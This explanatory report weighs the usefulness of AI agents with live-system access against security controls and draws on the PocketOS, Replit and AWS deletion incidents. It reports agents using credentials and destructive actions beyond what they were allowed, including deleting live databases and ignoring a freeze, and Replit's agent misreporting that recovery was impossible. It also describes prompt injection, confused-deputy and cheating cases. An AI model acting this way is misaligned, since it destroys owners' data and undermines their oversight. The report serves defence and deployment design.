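# Security trade-offs of giving autonomous AI agents access to live systems and to other agents

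## What AI agents are and why their access is both useful and dangerous

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot can explain how to dispute a bill, while an agent with the right access can find the bill, write to the company and record the refund when it arrives. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools, sometimes with several sub-agents. It adds that people can deploy such a system with little or no human oversight.

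Much of an AI agent's value lies in being able to change live systems, which are the ones real users or a business depend on, not test copies. The access that lets an agent do an hour of someone's work also lets it do damage, by mistake or because an attacker has steered it. Most safeguards either remove some of that access or make the agent wait, so deploying an agent involves deciding how much of the time it saves to give up for security.

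### The parts of an agent, and one request

The model is normally a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment. Tools are programs that the harness can run when the model calls for them, for instance to search the web, write a file or send an email. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next, such as the user's preferences. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. Like a new employee, an agent needs credentials to use the systems its work requires.

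*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a single request through an agent of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The message comes in through a gateway, which checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The harness then assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, any relevant memory (here, where the user lives) and the request itself, and passes it to the model. The model returns structured text that names a tool and the values to give it, in this case a call to the weather service. The harness runs the call, adds the forecast to a running list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then returns a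 call to write the figures to a file, and the harness runs that too. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps, and the user gets a reply.

The model only produces a line of text, and the harness writes to the spreadsheet with whatever credentials it holds. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the harness to the core of the operating system, which controls what that user can do. On this view, an agent's credentials and the rules of the systems it connects to set the upper limit on the damage it can do, at least as long as those rules hold.

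The forecast went into the same list of messages as the user's request. A forecast is harmless there, but an agent that reads email or web pages also adds strangers' text to the list, and the model can't reliably tell that text from the user's. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. A warning in the standing instructions offers only limited protection, because it is also just text in the model's input, and later text can override it.

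The harness also does not isolate anything by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The deployer has to set one up or check that the provider has done so.

### An invoice, handled three ways

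Companies know how to manage employees and conventional software. OpenAI uses the example of an invoice to show why neither way of managing fits an AI agent.

An employee, conventional software and an AI agent would all make the same payment on an approved invoice, but they process it differently. The employee compares it with the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything odd, and either goes ahead or asks. Conventional software runs fixed checks, pays if the invoice passes, and stops if the input falls outside its rules. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and can continue when some information is missing.

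Suppose invoice processing depends on a document-signing service, and the company's subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognizes that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone with the authority to approve it. The software stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay for it.

Every individual check might pass. The vendor can be approved, the amount can be under the limit, and the payment tool can be one the agent uses every day. But a renewal binds the company to a contract, which is not a job anyone gave the agent, and those checks don't cover that. OpenAI's remedy combines task-scoped access, which is permission limited to one task and expiring when the task ends, with an approval gate, where an agent must stop until a person or a separate system allows the action. Routine invoices then go through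 as before, and the renewal waits for approval.

The case is invented, and a good model might well stop and ask. Still, the agent's reasoning makes some sense, because somebody who wants invoices processed probably does want the signing service to keep working. The flexibility that leads to the unauthorised payment also lets an agent handle an oddly worded invoice that would have stopped conventional software. A company that wants that flexibility will have some risk of unauthorised payments, so it makes sense to put the limit outside the model, where it holds even if the model's judgement is poor. Under OpenAI's guide, the person or organisation that deployed the agent is responsible for the result either way.

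### Reach and blast radius

Two measures help in judging a deployment before anything goes wrong. An agent's reach is the data it can read, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its blast radius is the harm it could still do despite every enforced limit, such as a spending cap inside the payment system. A prompt asking the agent to be careful with money doesn't count as an enforced limit.

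OpenAI adds a third measure, the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make another decision. For the invoice agent with a gate on new contracts, that might be the largest invoice it can pay on its own.

An approval gate controls only the action it is placed on, so it is easy to put one in the wrong place or expect too much of it. Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The reviewer can stop a bad reply, but the agent has already read the customer's records by then, and rejecting the draft does not reverse that. The records' contents are now in the agent's list of messages, and if the harness runs on the company's own server but the model runs at an outside provider, they may already have been sent to that provider. The gate on replies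 also doesn't cover any other permitted way the agent has of sending information out.

The approval in this example limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read as many records as before. A company often can't undo a disclosure, whereas it can restore an altered record from a backup. The damage the customer-case agent could cause therefore depends on how many records it can open, as well as on who checks its letters.

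Reducing that number follows the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents and holds that a user or program should get only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two examples of excess access: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Neither sounds reckless, and people grant broad permissions because they are quicker to set up and keep the agent from getting stuck on the occasional task that needs extra access.

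Researchers measure that last benefit as utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent still completes in a security test. A defence that blocks every attack but also half of the legitimate tasks has low utility, and few people would keep using it.

### Why people grant the access anyway

An agent with wide access doesn't have to stop and ask for it, but a mistake can affect any system the agent can reach. Letting the agent read whatever arrives saves a person from sorting it first, but also lets outsiders put text in front of the model. An agent that can delegate can split a large job among other agents, though an error in one part can spread to the rest. Running unattended frees the person who would otherwise watch the agent, but that person might have noticed something wrong. Agents also work at the speed of software, so they can make many mistakes before anyone looks.

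Consumer products now combine several of these. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots assistant to subscribers paying $20 a month, after first offering it on a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Each one has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

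OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the dot has to know what the user bought, read a page that the shop controls, and work when nobody has asked it for anything. The approval step is sensibly placed, just before the dot makes a claim in the user's name, but as in the customer cases, the dot does all its reading before that step.

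ChatGPT dots can also sign in to websites. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. With the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't see the password. That protects the password well but does much less to limit what the dot can do on the site during the session. Limiting that requires other controls, some of which OpenAI has. Users decide what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before the dot acts.

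With Dots, a company designs the limits and the user adjusts them. OpenClaw leaves far more to the person who installs it. Such an agent needs keys to a model service, credentials for the user's accounts, access to local files and third-party plug-ins. People have trusted agents of this kind with smart-home devices and even stock trades. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, making it the site's sixth most-starred. Over 100 vulnerabilities in it had also been publicly catalogued since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. A star is only a bookmark, so the number of stars measures interest better than use. Even so, the known flaws do not seem to have deterred many people.

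Tighter controls are not always safer. OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less well governed tools. For example, an employee whose official agent often refuses requests may paste a customer file into a different one.

### Three sources of harm

Harm can start with an agent's own error, with manipulation by someone who lacks the authority to act directly, or with interactions between agents. Developers test for these separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's models, has different evaluations for obeying restrictions, prompt injection and unintended communication between agents. The examples below are hypothetical scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

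An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. This follows the instruction but leaves the system open to intruders. NIST treats this kind of risk, which comes from uncompromised models, separately from the risk of attack. Better defences against planted text would not prevent the harm, but letting the agent restart services without letting it change update settings would.

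Manipulation includes prompt injection, as when an agent that monitors email follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malware. It can also happen without hidden text. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group, who could not delete the firewall logs himself, asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have shown an intrusion. Here the agent is a confused deputy, a trusted program with wide access that someone with less access induces to act for them.

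The agent's obedience was the problem in that case, so a more obedient model would not have helped. A file system that blocked the agent from deleting logs would have helped, as would a check on whether the person asking had the right to order the deletion. The file system block would also work whether a malicious employee, a planted sentence or a misreading of the task led the agent to try.

When agents work together, a failure is harder to trace to any one of them. In another scenario from the same agencies, a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent keep delegating vaguely defined subtasks to one another. The tool calls multiply until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it begin to fail, one agent produces false output, and the agents downstream accept it as true. Someone who tested each agent alone might find nothing wrong. An enforced limit on how often agents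 may delegate, or on how long a job may run, would at least stop the tool calls from multiplying unchecked.

Trust between agents also makes blast radius harder to estimate. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, which its owners granted "to reduce friction" and reviewed only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow that nobody had rated as a serious risk, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The tool's blast radius seemed small based on its own permissions, but it included everything the procurement agent could do and some of what the agents relying on that agent would do next.

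## How much work agents save

How much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how much time the agent was saving and how much of that saving required the access the safeguard removes. Most published figures on time saved come from programming, where the tools already record who changed what and when.

### Three companies' own figures

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Memory errors kept crashing Bun, and Rust catches many of them before the code runs. The agents had 535,496 lines to translate. Up to 64 of them worked at once, all running Anthropic's model Claude. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the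 corrections. After 11 days every test passed, and Sumner merged the result into Bun's main code.

The model use came to about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the same job by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features.

The commit history documents the 11 days, but the three engineer-years are a guess by Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The guess could be low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old version keeps gaining features that the new one needs. But Sumner also writes that he would never have attempted the port without agents. The agents therefore benefited Bun by making the port possible, but they did not free three engineers for a year.

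Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions, so that figure includes a good deal of checking, but it leaves out the repairs that followed. The port broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed, and the team has also worked through the findings of 11 rounds of automated security review.

GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent involved more than one person and took about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. Stephen Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, argues that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". He puts the AI bill at around $120,000 and his own time at roughly three weeks, figures that Engineer's Codex (2026) summarises in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. He estimates that a whole team would once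 have needed a year or two.

GitHub promoted this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Milan Jovanović (2026) calls that claim true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates built the parts that connect the software to other programs and reviewed the work. The three weeks therefore don't include the time his colleagues spent reviewing it.

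No person read all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues review before they are added to the main code. If these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and the reviewers probably relied heavily on automated tests.

Figma, which makes design software, uses agents in its everyday work to investigate security alerts, search past incidents, check company systems and prepare code fixes. Its engineers now resolve complex alerts about 70% faster, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026). The figure is Figma's own, and it is ambiguous. An alert that used to take an hour might now take 18 minutes, or 35 if "faster" refers to the rate of work. The figure presumably includes the time engineers spend checking the agents' findings.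 It would not include the harm from wrongly dismissing a real intrusion, and a hasty dismissal would even make it look better.

### Which savings need a live system

Bun's agents worked on a copy of the code on a rented cloud machine and did not need a live system. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, showed whether the translation behaved like the original.

About two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, some of the heavier tests overloaded the machine. He enforced limits on memory and processor use rather than rely on instructions, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Because the machine was set aside for the port, each crash only delayed the work, whereas it would have caused an outage on a server with customers.

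The port depended on agents running without someone approving each step. They made 6,778 commits, or saved changes, in 11 days, about one every two and a half minutes, day and night. Keeping the agents away from live systems would have barely reduced Sumner's saving, whereas requiring a person to approve every change would have eliminated most of it.

Letting an agent run unattended and giving it access to live systems both mean trusting it more, but a company can do either without the other. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes its coding agent, Codex, working on a single task for six hours or more, often while the staff are asleep. Codex reads the application's logs, changes the code, restarts the application and tests it again. It can do all of this in a copy of the application that no customer uses.

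GitHub's port was closer to live use. The team replaced one component at a time in the main code and shipped 135 releases during the work, so new code could reach users long before the port was complete. This avoided a risky switch at the end. Still, an agent can contribute to such a project without credentials for the live service, because it only has to propose changes. Tests and reviewers check them, and the normal release process deploys them.

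Uber uses a similar arrangement for routine code cleanup. Its AutoClean system has removed more than 16,000 stale feature flags (leftover switches for turning parts of a program on or off) and over a million lines of code. Each change goes through separate automated validation and then human review by the team that owns the code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026).

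Figma's agents are different because a security alert concerns something happening now. They could search old incidents in a copy, but last night's copy can't show what a suspicious account did this morning. If an engineer had to gather that information for the agents, much of the saving would probably disappear. For this work, the agents need permission to read live systems. They can prepare a fix for an engineer to install, so they don't need permission to install it themselves.

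Some jobs are useful only if the agent carries out the last step on a live system. A test version of a shop can't refund anyone's money, and restarting a copy of a failed server doesn't bring the website back. Even in these jobs, most of the work may come before the last step. In the television example above, the dot does the tedious part before it asks for approval, so the user loses little by confirming the claim. A company whose server fails at three in the morning loses more if the agent has to wait for someone to wake up, so much of the agent's value in that case comes from being allowed to act alone.

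### What studies of many developers find

Companies rarely write about their disappointing projects, so studies that follow many people and include both good and bad results give a better idea of the typical gain.

The best-known trial, run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of their tasks. According to the results Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. METR timed tasks to completion, so the times include fixing the AI's mistakes along the way.

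Models have improved a great deal since, and METR has had trouble repeating the trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment that began in August 2025, but they consider its data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were probably the people who gained most from it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but they can't say by how much.

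The newest experiment avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task. It measured the benefit of a better model, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The hours include checking during the task but not repairs afterwards.

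*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an older and much larger randomised study of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the benefit, and senior developers who knew their code well got little or none. But almost all such research concerns one person using one assistant, so its findings may not apply to agents that work on their own for hours, let alone to teams of agents.

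The most useful evidence on agents comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The two Harvard researchers had records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. The records came from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that had not. This is weaker than a randomised trial, because a firm may adopt agents just when it is changing other things too. However, the study covers real work on a very large scale, including the checking and repair done during code review.

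Agents made developers more productive at coding, but not all of the gain reached the finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton call this a review bottleneck. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that AI tools were associated with smaller gains in projects and releases than in code changes. The number of new applications also rose without a matching rise in total use.

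These results are compatible with Bun's. A port is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do, and Bun also had thorough tests that worked in either language. In most programming, someone has to decide what the software should do and then judge whether it does it, and agents can produce code faster than people can judge it. A firm limited by how fast people can review code would gain little by giving its coding agents wider access.

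Profit is an even broader measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. While 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40%.

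Operating profit is what remains after running costs, so in principle it reflects the wages of people who check and repair an agent's work. But McKinsey asked people for their impressions and did not inspect accounts. The question also covers every kind of AI, and a company whose gain doubled would count the same in both years. The flat 37% is therefore poor evidence that agents save nothing, but it does suggest that the time individuals save often goes into something other than profit, or that the profit comes later.

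No single number summarises how much work agents save. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Why forecasts count for less

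A company deciding how far to restrict an agent will hear larger numbers than these, many from firms that sell AI or advice about it. GitHub's researchers measured 55% faster work with Copilot in a test where 95 developers each built the same small web server. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers, and notes that a much larger field experiment found a gain about half as large. Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements like GitHub's, because they can't be checked until later and sellers have little reason to make them modest.

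People with nothing to sell can also misjudge the gain, as METR's 16 developers did. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, based on a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, says that "the greatest gains still lie ahead". That may be true, but it doesn't show what a company would lose this year by keeping an agent off its live systems. McKinsey's surveys allow a rare comparison between a forecast and what happened. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had, and 39% expected it to in the year ahead.

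## Deciding what an agent may read, change and delete

Anyone deploying an agent has to decide whether it works on a test copy or the live system, whether it can change what it reads, how long its credentials last, and which of its actions someone could undo. Companies often settle these points by accident, when somebody hurriedly creates a key or keeps a default setting. That happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, and in April 2026 an agent deleted the company's live database.

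### The PocketOS deletion

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

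To do that, it needed an access token for Railway's systems, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the backups attached to it were deleted too.

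When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts of the case usually mention 30 hours, which is roughly how much time had passed when Crane published his post, not how long the outage lasted. Railway still could not tell him then whether it could recover anything, but the rental firms were already using the software again, with three months of data missing. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

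Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway had kept separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS went about two days without its recent data. Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay seems to have come from poor communication rather than the recovery itself.

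### A test copy or the live system

An agent that can reach only a test copy can't destroy anything a customer depends on, but somebody has to build the copy, keep it similar to the live system and move finished work to the live system. This takes little effort for a job like the Bun port, but a test copy doesn't suit work that needs current data.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had ordered it to change nothing during a code freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". At the time, an agent that was still building an app could reach the data of the finished one. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and added a planning-only mode,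 in which users can discuss work with the agent without putting live code at risk.

PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but the separation failed because a key to the live system was on the same machine. Abdelwahab remarks that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when Railway's interface treats them the same, while an agent often doesn't. A deployer therefore has to look for every credential the agent could find, as well as the ones it is supposed to use. This takes time and annoys developers who had a reason to keep those keys nearby. Crane later accepted this part of the blame in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026): "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

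A test copy does less to protect confidentiality. If it contains real customer records, an agent can leak them from the copy as easily as from the original. Invented records avoid the problem, but they may not contain the unusual cases that break software in real use.

### Reading without writing

When a job needs live data, the deployer can still give the agent read-only access. Connecting an agent to a familiar service often grants much more than read access. OpenAI distinguishes between searching a company's support tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service, because each carries a different risk.

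A read-only agent can't delete a database, but someone else has to make any change it recommends. That adds little work for Figma's security engineers. If the job is to correct 10,000 badly formatted addresses, however, read-only access removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

A middle course is to have the agent prepare changes that take effect only after someone has reviewed them, as Uber does for its code cleanup. Railway has a similar feature for infrastructure, which collects changes and lists them for the user before any go live. The delay depends on how long the changes wait for a reviewer.

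Read-only access also needs checking from time to time, because an update may give a connector the ability to write. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Somebody also needs to keep a list of what each agent's tools can do, both separately and in combination. An agent that can read sensitive records and send messages outside the company can leak those records, even if each permission looked harmless on its own. The risk is greater if outsiders can plant text in what the agent reads.

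### Standing credentials and task-scoped access

A standing credential works until someone cancels it, which suits scripts that run every night. Railway built its interface with such scripts in mind. The PocketOS token was a standing credential. It stayed in a file long after the web domain work it was created for, and anyone who found it could use it.

With task-scoped access, an agent gets new credentials for each task. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a user's request creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action. If the task needs more access, the agent pauses while a person or a policy decides whether to grant it.

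A credential broker is a trusted service that stores the real keys and sits between the agent and the systems they open, so the agent can use a key without seeing it. Suppose PocketOS had asked an agent to add a web domain through a broker. The model would return a tool call naming the domain, and the harness would pass the call to the broker with the task token. The broker would check that the task allowed domain changes, supply a suitable credential and forward the request to Railway. Only the result would come back to the model. Because the key never enters the model's list of messages, the model can't repeat it in an email or write it into a file. The key also wouldn't be stored on the developer's machine, where a later agent could find it.

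Hiding the key from an agent doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do, as with the saved logins that dots use. A broker that forwarded every request to Railway with full permissions would have forwarded the deletion too. Shutting down a broker stops it from issuing new credentials, but OpenAI points out that existing ones work until they expire or someone revokes them, which is a good reason to keep their lifetimes short.

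A company has to run and protect the broker, and describe in advance what access each kind of task needs. If the descriptions are too narrow, agents keep stopping, and if the broker fails, every agent that relies on it stops. For a developer who just wants to change a domain, creating one powerful key is much quicker.

Railway's design encouraged that shortcut. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab points out that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he admits that the process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with access to the whole account. Crane is still partly right, because the restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Even at the narrowest setting, a token created to manage the live service's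 domains might have been able to delete the live database.

Railway also offers a newer connection built for AI tools. It issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and gives the agent a fixed set of tools for the projects the user selects. This connection would have removed the stray key, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue with it is too strong.

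An agent can also end up with too much access when it is given the same permissions as the person operating it. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The Financial Times reported this from four unnamed people, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS had given Kiro the engineer's permissions, and the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that would normally have been required.

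In its public reply, Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and not AI. It says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees often have access they never use, which does little harm. An agent with the same permissions may try any of them if it seems to help with the task. OpenAI advises companies to give agents their own identities, so that an agent can have less access than the person it works for. The company then has more accounts to maintain, and the agent sometimes can't do what its user can.

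### Actions that someone can undo

At the time of the PocketOS deletion, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, according to Abdelwahab.

A delay of this kind holds nobody up, because the agent carries on with its work while the old data stays in storage for two more days. A company pays a little for that storage, and it may have to make exceptions for data that it must erase quickly. The confirmation step that Crane demands, which no agent can complete alone, would be more of a burden because a person would have to respond each time.

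The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes. But a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend might not discover the deletion until Monday.

Backups cover longer periods but less precisely. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. A customer with daily copies who immediately notices a deletion loses at most a day's records. Damage that goes unnoticed is harder to repair. If an agent starts entering wrong prices and nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy from before the error has expired. The customer must either restore a weekly copy and re-enter what has changed since, or find and correct the wrong prices by hand.

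Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. Crane objected that Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so one request could delete both. Railway also had off-site copies that the agent couldn't delete, but Crane didn't know he could get at them.

Lemkin didn't know what he could recover either. Replit's agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. In a post on 18 July, quoted by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack faults him for believing the agent and notes that Replit offered a one-click restore. Both founders would have known what they could recover if they had practised a restore beforehand. This might take a few hours and doesn't affect what the agent can do.

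Backups can't reverse every loss. AWS restored its service, but its customers had already gone 13 hours without it, and a disclosure can't be undone either. Only a limit that applies before the agent acts can prevent such losses.

### Why written rules did not stop the agents

The PocketOS and Replit agents both had instructions that should have stopped them. In the Replit case, Lemkin had declared a freeze. At PocketOS, Cursor's standing instructions and the company's project rules warned against destructive actions.

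The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's purpose clearly covers the deletion too, but the agent had to infer that while trying to fix something else. A written rule works only if the model recalls it, sees that it applies and gives it more weight than finishing the job.

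Instructions can reduce misbehavior, but they don't reliably prevent it. Michael Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the strictest wording, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Deployers should write such instructions, but 8.5% is far too high when the only copy of a customer database is at risk. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes break such instructions while referring to them in their reasoning.

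A limit enforced by the affected system doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. When a request reaches Railway, its software checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. OpenAI therefore recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, for example by having the code repository itself block unsafe changes.

Enforcing a rule doesn't prevent harm that the rule permits. Railway's interface checked the PocketOS token, but the token allowed the deletion. Fixed limits will also sometimes stop an agent from doing something that everyone involved would have wanted. OpenAI advises telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

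### A faulty agent or faulty permissions

The companies disagree about what went wrong. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" whose token had full permissions. Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. Amazon blamed its access settings. One way to test these explanations is to ask which single change would have prevented each loss.

At PocketOS, the deletion would not have happened if the agent had stopped to ask about the mismatched credential, if the token it used could change only domains, or if that token had not been on the computer. A delay on deletions would not have stopped the agent, but it would have let Crane reverse the damage in minutes. At Replit, the loss would not have happened if the agent had obeyed the freeze or had been unable to reach the live database. At AWS, the incident would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair, if the engineer's role had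 carried fewer permissions, or if a second engineer had reviewed the plan.

Both explanations pass the test in all three cases, because each loss required a bad action and permission to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't show that the agent's involvement was "a coincidence", as the company put it. Whether it was depends on how often an engineer would choose to delete and rebuild a system that customers were using. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes with or without them. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

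Permissions are the more useful explanation of these incidents for a deployer, even though the agents behaved badly, because a deployer can change permissions beforehand. Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model on the market and had given it explicit rules, but he could not buy an agent that was certain to stop and ask. He could have removed the token, which would have worked with any model. Replit and Amazon also responded mainly by changing access. Replit separated its databases, and Amazon required peer review before anyone gets access to production systems.

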